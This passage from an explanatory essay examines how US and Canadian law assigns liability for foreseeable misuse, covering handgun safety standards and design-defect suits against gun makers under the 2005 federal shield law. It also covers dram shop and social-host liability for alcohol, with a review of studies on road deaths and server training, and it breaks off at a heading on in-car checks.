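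A judge dismissed the case in 2022. A month later, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then sent the case back. Under *Bruen*, a court asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers what the challenger wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Courts may not weigh a law's benefits against its burdens.

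That last point makes the constitutional question very different from the one engineers and product-liability juries ask. The risk-utility test centers on how many toddlers a ten-pound trigger prevents from firing a gun and how many women it also prevents, and *Bruen* gives a judge almost no way to consider either number.

Chief Judge Denise Casper (2025), in *Granata v. Campbell*, upheld the rules on both steps, finding that they didn't meaningfully limit anyone's right to have a gun. Two of the four individuals remained in the case, and each already owned fourteen guns. At least 1,029 handgun models met all the requirements, which is also some evidence that makers can comply without great difficulty, although the state doesn't test the childproofing. The exemption for private sales weakens the rules as a safety measure, but it helped them survive in court, because Casper noted that people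 can still buy noncompliant pistols privately. Private sales made up about one in six of the handgun sales reported in the state in 2024.

For historical support, she relied on an 1805 Massachusetts law under which inspectors test-fired gun barrels before sale, old limits on storing gunpowder, bans on guns rigged to fire at intruders, and nineteenth-century laws that kept pistols and toy pistols from children. The barrel law is the best known but not the closest fit. It was aimed at barrels that burst, which a court today would call a manufacturing defect, while the childproofing rule is aimed at guns that work as their makers intended. The laws on children share the rule's purpose, but they restricted whom a seller could supply and did not regulate the design of real pistols. How much that difference matters depends on how loosely a judge reads "relevantly similar," the Supreme Court's phrase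 for a close enough match.

The challengers appealed, and in January 2026 the federal government took their side. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* argues that a state may not ban the sale of any weapon in common use by law-abiding citizens, even if it calls the ban a safety standard. On this view, judges should defer to the public on which guns are useful.

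That would protect a design because it is popular. If most makers sell pistols with five-pound triggers and no grip safety, those pistols are in common use, and a state could not keep them out of shops no matter how many children fired them. *Dreisonstok*, which compared a vehicle only with others like it, raised the same problem for cars.

The First Circuit heard argument on September 9, 2026, and the Coalition's case page listed no decision as of late November. The same court upheld Massachusetts's ban on assault weapons in July (Birle, 2026, *First Circuit upholds Massachusetts 'assault weapons' ban*). But the Supreme Court is due to consider such bans, and its ruling could also change the test for handgun rules. If Massachusetts loses the handgun case, dealers there could sell pistols with lighter triggers. An injured person could still sue the company that chose the trigger, as a Los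 Angeles police officer did in *Chavez v. Glock* after his three-year-old son shot him.

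## Firearms: when a maker answers for a user's mistake or crime

Glock argued that Officer Chavez caused his own injury by leaving a loaded pistol where a three-year-old could reach it. Gun makers raise some version of this defense in most design suits, and its strength depends on who misused the gun and how.

Few design changes would stop a robber from deliberately shooting a shopkeeper without also stopping the owner from firing, because a pistol that fires reliably for its owner will fire reliably for the robber. A design that can tell users apart, such as a grip safety or a fingerprint lock, might keep a child or a stranger from firing the gun and inconvenience the owner little. An owner or police officer can also fire by mistake, for example by catching the trigger while holstering, and here the maker has to guard against an error by the person it built the gun for.

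American law shields gun makers from liability for most crimes committed with their guns, but it often lets a jury decide whether they are liable for an owner's mistake. When a child fires the gun, the maker's liability can depend on the child's age.

### What Congress barred in 2005

In the late 1990s about thirty cities and counties, starting with New Orleans and Chicago, sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Many accused the companies of continuing to supply dealers who sold to criminals, and some complained about missing safety features. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. One of its stated purposes is to stop suits over harm "solely caused by the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun that worked as designed.

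The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act requires courts to dismiss most civil suits against gun makers or sellers that result from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. Breaking any law on the use of guns counts as unlawful misuse, even if the violation isn't a crime. The Act doesn't bar a suit by an owner whose pistol goes off by accident, if no law was broken.

Three of the six exceptions come up most often. A victim can sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. A victim can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if that led to the injury. The third exception allows suits over a defect in design or manufacture if the injury happened while someone was using the gun as intended or in a "reasonably foreseeable manner."

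By itself, the exception for defects would allow most suits over foreseeable misuse, but Congress limited it. If a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" made the gun fire, courts must treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, meaning the only cause that can make anyone liable. In an ordinary product case, a jury might put 80 percent of the blame on a reckless shooter and 20 percent on the company that left out a safety device, but the Act sets the company's share at zero if the shooter's act was such a crime.

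This limit decided a Pennsylvania case. In March 2016 a fourteen-year-old boy picked up a pistol with its magazine removed, assumed it was empty and pulled the trigger. A round was still in the chamber, and it killed his thirteen-year-old friend J.R. Gustafson. J.R.'s parents sued the manufacturer, Springfield Armory. According to the Pennsylvania Superior Court, they argued that the pistol should have had a device to stop it from firing without its magazine.

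In *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ended the suit. The judges held that the boy's choice to pull the trigger was the volitional act, even though he hadn't meant to fire a bullet. Pulling the trigger was also a criminal offense, since a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter. The Illinois Supreme Court had decided a nearly identical case the same way in 2009. In Arizona, a federal judge dismissed a suit against Glock even though nobody had charged the fourteen-year-old girl who fired the gun.

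The Gustafsons pointed to the word "solely" in the Act's statement of purpose and argued that the missing device had also caused J.R.'s death. The judges answered that a statement of purpose can't narrow the plain words of the rule that follows it. That reading is reasonable, but it has an odd result. A device that disables a pistol when the magazine is out is meant for people who wrongly think the gun is empty. Pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger on that assumption is often a crime, so when the victim is someone other than the shooter, the Act bars the suits most likely to show the device's value.

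The Gustafsons took the case to the US Supreme Court. As the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch* (2025) explains, they objected that Congress had told judges to dismiss claims based on judge-made state law while allowing claims based on state statutes.

### Suing over crimes

Mexico tried to use the exception for companies that knowingly break laws on gun sales. It sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who armed drug cartels. Mexico said the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

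The Supreme Court rejected the suit 9–0 on June 5, 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court held that the Act barred the case because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the dealers' unlawful sales. To aid and abet a crime, a company has to take part in it and want it to succeed. Knowing that some dealers break the law and doing little about it isn't enough. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep honest (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

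Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that the ruling did not give gun makers complete immunity. A plaintiff with evidence that a company took part in particular illegal sales could still sue. The justices also had no reason to interpret the exception for design defects.

States have also used the exception for broken sales laws by passing new ones. According to Insurance Journal (2026), a 2021 New York law requires gun companies to use reasonable safeguards against trafficking, theft and buyers who act as a front for someone else. State and local officials and members of the public can sue under it. Giffords, a gun-control group that tracks these laws, lists eleven states that have them. Connecticut had no such law when families sued the rifle's manufacturer after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, so they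 relied on the state's general law on unfair trade practices. They settled for $73 million in 2022.

The gun industry's trade association challenged New York's law, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court left it in force. In a statement published in the Miami Herald, the association called lawsuits over criminal misuse "akin to holding Anheuser-Busch and Ford Motor Company responsible" for drunk driving.

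Ford is a poor example for the association. Under *Larsen*, a carmaker can owe damages for the extra harm its design causes, even if a drunk driver caused the crash. When a robber shoots someone, there is usually no such extra harm. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that gun makers should pay for crime in general, but it is weaker against New York's law, which makes a company liable for how it sells guns.

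### Thirty cents of parts

Before the Act, a New Mexico case about the same mistake as in *Gustafson* had the opposite outcome. In January 1993 fifteen-year-old Michael Brummett bought a .22 pistol, the J-22, for $40 from a man in an Albuquerque parking lot. He took it to the house of his fourteen-year-old friend Sean Smith. Michael removed the magazine and took it with him to the bathroom, thinking this made the gun safe for the others to look at. The others passed the gun around, and fifteen-year-old D.J. Valencia pulled the trigger. The bullet hit Sean in the mouth and seriously injured him.

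Sean and his parents settled with the boys' families and pursued claims against the manufacturer, Bryco Arms, and its distributor. They argued that the pistol should have had a device to stop it from firing without the magazine, an indicator to show a round in the chamber, and a warning on the gun itself. They had evidence that parts for the device would have cost 22 cents and parts for the indicator 8 cents. A 1912 patent had already described this kind of accident and a way to prevent it. Bryco and the distributor admitted that a magazine device would have prevented the shot, and Bryco's newer pistols had one.

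The companies answered that the J-22 had worked as designed, that it had a manual safety, and that no one could have foreseen such reckless behavior by boys who had been taught better. The trial judge agreed that the gun wasn't defective and said any new safety requirement should come from the legislature.

In *Smith v. Bryco Arms* (2001), the New Mexico Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge. The court saw no reason to exempt guns from ordinary product law and thought their danger was "all the more reason" to let juries examine the design. It also left a jury to decide whether the misuse was foreseeable, and the jury could reduce the companies' share of liability to reflect D.J.'s fault. The court did not decide whether the J-22 was defective.

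At thirty cents a gun, fitting both parts to all 4 million guns that makers were producing each year would have cost about $1.2 million, less than the value American agencies put on preventing a single death. That figure leaves out the cost of redesigning the guns and any loss of usefulness. Some buyers don't want a magazine device, because it stops the pistol from firing while they change magazines. Even so, it is hard to see how a jury that accepted the Smiths' figures could find the J-22's design reasonable.

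A court that follows *Gustafson* would probably dismiss the Smiths' suit today, because D.J. chose to pull the trigger and a prosecutor could call that negligent use of a gun.

### A three-year-old and a police pistol

Enrique Chavez had learned at the Los Angeles police academy to carry his gun ready to fire, on duty and off. He often left a loaded pistol in his truck overnight to have it on the way to work. In July 2006 he had two in the truck, a Beretta and a Glock 21. The next day he was called to testify in court and had to drop off his son Collin on the way. He had moved the child seat to his wife's car, so he buckled Collin into the truck's rear jump seat. He saw the Beretta but forgot the Glock. At a red light Collin picked up the Glock and shot his father in the back, paralyzing him from the waist down.

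Chavez sued Glock, among others. Glock's expert measured the pistol's trigger pull at just over 6.5 pounds, and the gun had no manual safety or grip safety. Glock replied that the police department had chosen that trigger. Light triggers help officers shoot quickly and accurately, and officers under stress sometimes forget to release a manual safety.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Chavez v. Glock, Inc* (2012), the judges sorted his claims:

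- The missing manual safety could not have caused the injury, because Chavez always left the one on his Beretta off.
- The claim that Glock should have warned him about holsters failed, because he was a trained user who already knew the pistol's features.
- The design passed the consumer-expectations test, since no reasonable buyer expects a loaded gun within a child's reach to be safe.
- Under the risk-utility test, a jury had to decide whether the pistol should have had a grip safety or a heavier trigger.

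California makes that last test easier for plaintiffs than most states do. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Chavez's argument for a grip safety was stronger than his argument for a heavier trigger. His expert said that a three-year-old's hand was probably too small to squeeze the grip and reach the trigger, though Glock's expert thought a child using both hands might manage it. Chavez's expert also said that the American military had used a pistol with a grip safety until the mid-1980s. On trigger weight, the judges cited the study by Naureckas and colleagues as the sort of evidence a jury could use. In that study, a ten-pound trigger had a three in four chance of stopping a child in Collin's age group. But Collin had pulled more than 6.5 pounds, so he was probably stronger than many children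 his age, and the chance that a ten-pound trigger would have stopped him was lower.

Glock also invoked the 2005 Act, arguing that Chavez had committed a crime by storing the pistol badly and that this crime was the sole cause of the injury. The judges disagreed because the crime has to be the act that fires the gun, and storing the pistol badly was too remote from the shot. In 2012, however, a Massachusetts appeals court treated a man's illegal possession of a gun as the act that made it fire.

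Under *Chavez* and *Gustafson* together, a victim can sue over a missing safety device if a toddler fires the gun, but usually not if a fourteen-year-old does. This distinction makes sense for assigning blame, because a fourteen-year-old should know better. But it is a poor guide to design, because many of the people that loading indicators and magazine devices could stop are teenagers.

### The Sig Sauer P320

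Officers and other owners have filed more than a hundred suits over the P320, a pistol that Sig Sauer sells mainly to police and the military. Most say the pistol fired when they had not meant to fire it, often while it was in a holster. In most of these cases the injured person was the owner, who had broken no law, so the 2005 Act does little to block the suits.

The suits over Sig's P320 pistol allege that it can fire without anything touching the trigger, which would be a malfunction, and that it has too few safeguards against firing when something brushes the trigger. Many P320s have no manual safety lever, which Sig offers as an option. They also lack a trigger tab, a small lever in the face of the trigger that must be pressed before the trigger will move. A tab can stop a shot when something catches the edge of the trigger, but it can't do much about a finger that presses the middle.

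Juries have split. In 2024 a Georgia jury awarded about $2.3 million to one owner, and a Philadelphia jury awarded $11 million to an Army veteran whose holstered pistol fired in his pocket as he went down stairs.

Sig Sauer won a federal jury trial in Maine in August 2026. David Cole, a sheriff's detective, said his Sig pistol had shot him in the leg during a search while his hands were nowhere near it. *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the nine jurors unanimously found no defect and no negligence. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had thrown out a class action over the pistol.

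In November a federal jury in New York found for Michael Colwell, a police officer in Troy. During a training drill in 2021, he had holstered his P320 and was reaching across his body for a mock taser when the pistol fired into his thigh. According to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026), a judge dismissed the main claims in 2024 after excluding the opinions of Colwell's experts on the cause, but an appeals court revived the case. The trial judge let the jury see videos of other P320s firing but did not allow expert testimony on causation.

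Sig says it will appeal. Its lawyer said both sides had agreed that a trigger pull fired the gun. She said there was no credible evidence that anything but Colwell's finger had pulled the trigger, called the claim that a tab would have helped "purely speculative" and said the jury never saw the pistol. The company also counts 26 dismissals or defense verdicts in P320 cases. In one of them, in Georgia, an officer admitted that the shot came from a trigger pull, according to Sig Sauer's *Georgia State Court Dismisses P320 Case* (2026).

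Sig's reply is strong against the first complaint. The military inspected 113,479 of its versions of the pistol and declared them safe, but those versions have a manual safety lever, so the inspection is weak evidence about pistols without one. A trigger pull doesn't answer the second complaint, because a safety is meant to stop some unintended pulls from firing the gun. The plaintiff still has to show that the missing part would have prevented this shot. If Colwell's finger pressed the trigger squarely, a tab probably would not have helped. A manual safety might have, but only if he had switched it on, and Chavez's habit with his Beretta shows that officers may not do so.

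New Hampshire, where Sig has its headquarters, no longer lets juries decide much of this question. A law that Governor Kelly Ayotte signed in May 2025 bars product-liability claims against gun makers based on the presence or absence of four features: an external safety, a magazine device, a loading indicator and technology that recognizes an authorized user. People can still sue over manufacturing defects. Supporters wanted to protect a large local employer from suits over features that customers could choose for themselves.

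That argument is reasonable for a manual safety, which some police departments reject after careful testing. It is much weaker for the other three features, which Vernick and his colleagues studied, because many of the people these features could save did not choose the gun. The New Hampshire law does not bind plaintiffs elsewhere when another state's law applies to their case. New Jersey has sued Sig for consumer fraud and wants a court to order a recall.

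### Pistols that are easily made automatic

Some recent suits concern misuse that is plainly criminal. Illegal devices can make certain semiautomatic pistols fire continuously, like machine guns. Federal agents recovered 5,454 conversion devices from 2017 through 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years. Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, saying that the company had long known how easily criminals could convert its pistols and had not changed the design. Minnesota and New Jersey filed similar suits that December.

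Glock's defenders say that it sells a legal pistol, other people make the conversion devices, and federal law already punishes those who use them. They also point out that criminals might learn to convert a new design and that millions of the old pistols would stay in circulation.

Those are fair doubts about how much a redesign would achieve. But a heavy trigger burdens every lawful owner, whereas a change that only made conversion harder would not burden them unless it also made the pistol less reliable or more expensive. Under the risk-utility test, even a modest reduction in shootings might justify such a change.

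The 2005 Act makes it hard for a case to reach that test. Converting a pistol and shooting someone with it are crimes, so the exception for design defects usually does not apply. Governments therefore rely on laws about how companies sell guns. According to Giffords, California's law presumes that a gun is abnormally dangerous if the company designs, sells or markets it in a way that foreseeably promotes illegal conversion. In October 2025 California also passed a law barring dealers from selling easily converted pistols from July 2026, and gun-rights groups sued to block it. The same month, Glock announced that it was discontinuing many of its models and introducing a new line, though it did not attribute the change to the lawsuits.

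A company can object that these laws actually regulate design, while the Act's exception covers only laws "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. States can answer that a ban on selling a certain design is a law about sales. If courts accept that answer, a legislature can make a company responsible for a crime that the company could have made harder to commit, even though a jury applying ordinary product law cannot.

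## Alcohol: server liability and what it has achieved

The gun industry's comparison would have been weaker if its trade association had picked a bar instead of Anheuser-Busch, because in most American states a bar that keeps serving a plainly drunk customer can owe damages to a cyclist he hits on the way home. The customer also owes damages and can go to prison. Alcohol is a good test of whether holding a supplier responsible for a user's conduct prevents harm, because states adopted the rule at different times and researchers have decades of road deaths to compare.

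### The old rule and the first exceptions

For a long time, American courts held that the customer's drinking, not the sale of alcohol, was the proximate cause of an injury, because the customer's own decisions came between the sale and the crash. Maryland's highest court wrote in 1951 that "human beings, drunk or sober, are responsible for their own torts" (wrongs that people can sue over).

That reasoning fits the first drink much better than the ninth, because by the ninth alcohol has impaired the judgment the customer needs to refuse it.

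Legislatures made the first exceptions during the nineteenth-century temperance movement, when states began passing dram shop acts, named after the small measure in which taverns sold spirits. Wisconsin passed an early one in 1849. These acts let families sue saloon keepers, and a typical plaintiff was a wife whose husband had drunk away the money she and the children lived on. Many states repealed their acts after Prohibition ended in 1933, but Illinois, which passed one in 1872, still has one.

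Cars gave judges a reason to reconsider. In *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959), several New Jersey taverns had served an eighteen-year-old when the legal age was twenty-one. He drove off and hit a car, killing Arthur Rappaport, whose widow sued the taverns. New Jersey had no dram shop act, but it banned sales to minors and to visibly drunk people, and its supreme court reasoned that the ban was meant to protect the public as well as the drinker. Tavern keepers knew that customers came and went by car, so they could foresee the crash. The Eighth Circuit used similar reasoning about carmakers and collisions nine years later in *Larsen*.

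California followed in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971). Sager owned a lodge near the top of Mount Baldy, and the only way down was a steep, narrow, winding road. According to the complaint, his bar served O'Connell from about 10 p.m. until after 5 a.m., and Sager knew that O'Connell would have to drive down. O'Connell crossed into the oncoming lane and hit Vesely's car. The California Supreme Court called the old rule "patently unsound" and allowed the suit.

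*Vesely* remained law for seven years. In 1978, after the same court had extended liability to private hosts, the legislature passed a law that rejected the decision by name and declared that drinking alcohol, rather than serving it, was the proximate cause of such injuries. The main exception was for sellers who served an obviously drunk minor. Congress did the same for guns in 2005 when it made a shooter's crime the "sole proximate cause" of an injury. In both cases lawmakers were deciding who should pay, though the wording sounds like a finding about what caused the harm.

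### Private hosts and the Canadian cases

Donald Gwinnell drove his friend Joseph Zak home one evening in New Jersey and stayed for an hour or two, drinking Scotch. Zak walked him to his car and watched him drive off. Zak later phoned to check that Gwinnell had got home and learned that he had been in a head-on collision. Marie Kelly, in the other car, was badly hurt. Gwinnell's blood alcohol concentration was 0.286 percent, more than three times today's usual limit of 0.08. An expert estimated that he had had about thirteen drinks, though the Zaks remembered two or three.

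In *Kelly v. Gwinnell* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a host who serves an adult guest, knowing that the guest is drunk and will drive, can be liable to the people the guest injures. Justice Marie Garibaldi dissented. She pointed out that a bar has trained staff, controls the drinks and can spread the cost over its customers, while a host at a party may be cooking, may not know how much anyone has had, and may be drinking too.

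Her objection is a good one, because it concerns who can easily prevent the harm, and a host often can't. Zak could have done so more easily than most hosts, since he had one guest and walked him to the car. In 1987 the New Jersey legislature kept the rule but narrowed it. If the guest's blood alcohol was below 0.10 percent, the law now presumes conclusively that the guest was not visibly drunk. Few states followed New Jersey on adult guests, but by 2014 thirty-one allowed some claims against hosts over underage drinkers.

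In Canada's leading case, the staff of the Jordan House Hotel knew the customer, Menow, well. The hotel had once banned him for drunken behavior and let him back on condition that a responsible adult came with him. One night his companion left, the bar served him for hours, and the staff put him out when he began bothering other customers. He set off on foot along a highway, where a car hit him. In 1973 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hotel should have seen him home safely, which would have taken no more than a phone call. The trial judge had split the fault equally among Menow, the driver and the hotel.

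So the hotel had to pay part of the drinker's losses, and he bore a third of them himself because he was drunk. In *Stewart v. Pettie* (1995), the same court said that a bar's duty extends to other people on the road. But it cleared a dinner theater that had served a man a great deal of rum, because his wife and sister were sitting with him, both sober, and the staff could reasonably assume that one of them would drive. In 2006 the court declined to put a similar duty on private hosts.

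### What the injured person has to prove

Two kinds of customer usually trigger the duty: a minor and a visibly drunk adult. The rules for adults vary a great deal.

| State | When a bar is liable to someone an adult customer injures |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Its drinks made the customer drunk, and the drunkenness was one cause of the injury |
| Texas | The customer was so obviously drunk that he was a clear danger to himself and others |
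| Missouri | The customer was significantly uncoordinated or had significant physical dysfunction |
| California | Almost never |
| Maryland | Never |

Illinois comes close to strict liability because it doesn't require the bartender to have noticed that the customer was drunk. Maryland's highest court kept the old rule against server liability as recently as 2013, in a case over the death of a ten-year-old girl. Seven states had no server liability under statutes or court decisions when Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues (2011) reviewed the subject for an American public-health task force in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*.

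Where the law requires that the customer was visibly drunk, this is usually the hardest part to prove. A blood test after the crash shows how much the driver drank, but not how he looked an hour earlier, and heavy drinkers can seem sober at blood alcohol levels that would leave most people unable to stand. Plaintiffs rely on bar tabs, testimony from other customers and, now, security video.

The Massachusetts plaintiff in *Cimino v. Milford Keg* (1982) had unusually good evidence. One bar served a loud, vulgar customer six or more White Russians. About fifteen minutes later he walked into another bar "totally drunk," still holding a White Russian, and the staff refused to serve him. Soon afterward he drove onto a sidewalk and killed a pedestrian. The second bar's refusal helped prove that the first bar should have stopped serving him. Refusing service has limits, though, since it did not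 keep him from driving.

Many states limit how much a successful plaintiff can collect. Connecticut, for example, caps damages under its dram shop act at $250,000. Suppose a drunk driver leaves a cyclist with $2 million in losses and carries only $25,000 of insurance. With the cap, she collects at most $275,000 unless the driver has money of his own. Under the cap, the bar's insurer also pays no more for the worst crash a customer can cause than for a moderately bad one, so it has less reason to care how the bar is run.

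In Texas, a bar avoids liability if it requires its servers to take an approved course, the server involved took it, and the bar didn't encourage anyone to break the rules. This gives every bar an inexpensive way to protect itself, and so a reason to train its servers. But a certificate shows only that the server took the course. A bar that trains everyone and then makes its money from people who drink too much may still avoid liability unless the plaintiff can show that managers encouraged servers to break the rules.

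### The driver still answers for the crash

Server liability adds a second defendant but doesn't give the driver a defense. He still faces prosecution, and he can't expect to avoid paying damages by telling a jury that the bar should have cut him off.

In *F.F.P. Operating Partners v. Duenez* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court had to decide how to divide liability between an alcohol seller and a drunk driver. A convenience store had sold beer to an obviously drunk man, who drove about a mile and a half and hit a car carrying a family of five. The trial judge entered a judgment of about $35 million against the store's owner without letting the jury assign the driver any of the responsibility. The supreme court ordered a new trial so that the jury could. Under that ruling, the store pays for its own share of the responsibility, though a defendant found more than half responsible can still owe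 the whole amount.

States differ on whether a drunk customer who hurts himself can sue the bar. New York doesn't allow it. New Jersey does, but tells the jury to count his fault against him. In Shavell's model, New York's rule gives the drinker more reason to be careful, though it is doubtful how much that matters after many drinks.

Victims have the most to gain from being able to sue the bar as well as the driver, because drunk drivers often can't pay damages. Whether server liability also makes the roads safer depends on how bars respond to it.

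### What the studies of road deaths found

Rammohan and colleagues found eleven studies of dram shop liability. Ten compared American states with and without liability over several years, using statistical models to adjust for other differences between the states.

| Outcome | Studies | Change associated with dram shop liability |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related road deaths | 6 | Median fall of 6.4%, range 3.7% to 11.3% |
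| All road deaths | 2 | Median fall of 4.8% |
| All road deaths among underage drinkers | 4 | Falls of 2.2% to 13.0% |
| Self-reported binge drinking | 2 | Falls of 1.2% and 2.4%, neither significant |

The task force called this strong evidence. NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths in 2024 from crashes involving a driver over the legal limit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). If the 6.4 percent figure held today and every state had these laws, the laws would be preventing roughly 800 deaths a year.

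The true effect may be smaller than the six studies found. Most of them used the same states and many of the same years, mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, so their similar results are much weaker evidence than similar results from six independent studies.

Campaigners had also made drunk driving disgraceful in those years, and states were raising the drinking age, lowering the legal limit and taking licenses away. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* describes evidence linking each of those changes independently to fewer deaths. An analysis of fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005, described in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*, attributed 44 percent of the fall to five basic alcohol laws, none of them a dram shop law, and much of the rest to an older population and more women drivers. A state trying to reduce drunk driving might make several of these changes at once, so a model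 can easily attribute the effect of one law to another.

The economist Christopher Ruhm, whose 1996 study is among the six, found that most alcohol regulations had little or no effect on road deaths once he allowed for grassroots campaigns, other new laws and the state of the economy. Higher beer taxes still appeared to save lives.

The review's own numbers also raise the possibility that states with dram shop liability were getting safer for other reasons. Alcohol was involved in roughly half of American road deaths in the 1980s, so a law that cut those deaths by 6.4 percent and left the others alone should have cut the total by about 3 percent. The two studies of all road deaths found a median fall of 4.8 percent. They used different data and methods, so the gap may mean nothing.

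Binge drinking is the other unresolved issue. If bars were refusing drunk customers, people should have reported fewer binges, but the two studies that measured this found little change. Perhaps bars responded by calling more taxis, which would save lives without reducing anyone's drinking. Surveys of servers do give some support to the idea that the law changes what bars do. Staff who feel a real threat of a lawsuit report more responsible practices, while the level of police enforcement makes little difference.

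Newer work finds smaller effects. In 2016, James Fell and his colleagues tested twenty laws on underage drinking against the ratio of drinking to non-drinking drivers under twenty-one in fatal crashes. Dram shop liability was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in that ratio and civil liability for private hosts with a 1.7 percent fall, but laws requiring buyers to register beer kegs were associated with a 9.6 percent rise. Keg registration is unlikely to make teenagers drive drunk, so the method can evidently produce misleading results several times as large as the dram shop effect.

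In a 2010 study, Angela Dills examined laws that make adults liable when minors drink at their parties. The laws were associated with a 9 percent fall in drunk-driving deaths among people aged 18 to 20, while deaths in sober crashes didn't change. Safer cars or roads should have reduced both, but a local campaign against drunk driving could still explain the result.

Most of the evidence also predates the caps and stricter standards of proof that many states have since adopted. Rammohan and colleagues warned that these limits might have weakened the effect, and they found no study comparing the costs of dram shop liability with its benefits. Such liability probably saves some lives, but the 6.4 percent estimate seems nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

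### Two lawsuits in Texas

The eleventh study, by Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder (1991), examined what happened in one state, Texas, after the families of people killed by drunk drivers sued bars there in 1983 and 1984. Newspapers and the alcohol trade press covered both suits widely.

Wagenaar and Holder compared single-vehicle crashes at night in Texas with those in the other 47 contiguous states. Researchers often use such crashes to estimate drunk driving, because the drivers have often been drinking and police do not test everyone. The crashes fell by 6.6 percent after the first suit and by a further 5.3 percent after the second, or about 11.5 percent together.

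Texas's highest court didn't recognize a bar's liability until 1987, in *El Chico v. Poole*. If the two earlier suits were responsible, bars changed their habits because they read that they might have to pay damages, before anyone knew whether the law would require it. That is plausible, since bar owners and their insurers read the trade press.

The finding also rests on only two dates. The margins of error put the first fall between about 0.5 and 11.3 percent and the second between 0.4 and 10.1 percent, so either effect could be close to zero. Comparing Texas with other states controls for national trends, but not for other events in Texas. The state introduced a tougher drunk-driving law in January 1984, in the middle of the period, and monthly crash counts make it hard to separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of a law introduced within months of it.

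### Training the people who pour

Legally drunk drivers are more likely to be coming from a bar or restaurant than from any other single place, according to *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, and breath tests have found about a third of people leaving bars over the legal limit. Bartenders are therefore well placed to help prevent drunk driving, if they know the signs of intoxication and are willing to lose the sale.

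Oregon began requiring training for servers in December 1986. Holder and Wagenaar (1994) estimated that the same kind of nighttime crashes there had fallen by 4 percent after six months, 11 percent after a year, 18 percent after two years and 23 percent after three. One would expect a gradual decline as more of the state's servers took the course, and this pattern makes a coincidence less likely than a sudden drop would. But 23 percent is a surprisingly large drop for a short course, and drunk driving was falling across the country for other reasons.

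Randomized trials have provided less support for training. Traci Toomey of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues sent actors who pretended to be drunk into Midwestern bars and shops, and about four in five attempts to buy alcohol succeeded. In a later trial with 231 bars, they trained the managers of only some. A month afterward, the trained bars were selling to the actors 23 percent less often than before, but within three months the rate had returned to its original level. A second program, which combined online and in-person lessons, produced no significant fall in these sales.

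A trial of this kind isolates the effect of training, which Oregon's crash figures can't do. The two results are still compatible, because the effects of voluntary training may wear off, while a state that requires the course for every server's permit could get a lasting change.

Police checks might deter servers from selling to drunk customers, but the evidence conflicts. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, undercover officers visited bars and sent the owners reports. A year later, sales to people pretending to be drunk had fallen by 14.8 percent relative to comparison bars, and the share of arrested drunk drivers who named one of the targeted bars as their last stop had fallen by 36.3 percent. The program cost about $84,000. A similar program in Washington State was associated with 31.2 percent fewer monthly arrests traced to the targeted bars, but sales to people pretending to be drunk rose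 by 82.6 percent. Rammohan and colleagues concluded that two studies with conflicting results couldn't settle the question.

### Why brewers seldom pay

A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and refuse to serve them, but a brewer or distiller can't tell which bottles will end up with drunk drivers, so it can't withhold those without withholding the rest. In *Maguire v. Pabst Brewing* (1986), the Iowa Supreme Court rejected a claim that a brewer's advertising, by encouraging people to drink, made it liable to a woman hit by a drunk driver.

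Claims about inadequate warnings haven't helped plaintiffs much more. Since 1989, Congress has required alcoholic drinks to carry a warning label that mentions driving, a danger most buyers already knew about. In *Hon v. Stroh Brewery* (1987), however, a federal appeals court let a jury consider whether a brewer should have warned that moderate drinking could damage the pancreas, because that danger wasn't common knowledge.

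Caffeinated alcoholic drinks are the closest alcohol comes to a case about product design. Caffeine can make people feel less drunk than they are, which weakens their only warning to stop, and it may also make them look less drunk to a bartender. In November 2010 the Food and Drug Administration warned four companies that the added caffeine was unsafe, and the maker of Four Loko, the best-known brand, removed it. The producer could remove this danger without ruining the product, since the drink still got people drunk, and regulators acted against the producer rather than the shop.

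For ordinary beer and whiskey, the burden stays with whoever deals with the customer in person, which leaves out a lot of drinking. In surveys from 2003 and 2004, bars, clubs and restaurants accounted for 54.3 percent of binge-drinking episodes, homes for 35.7 percent and other places for the rest. No bartender can refuse someone who drinks alone at home and then drives, but a safeguard built into the car could work wherever the driver drank.

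### Moving the check into the car

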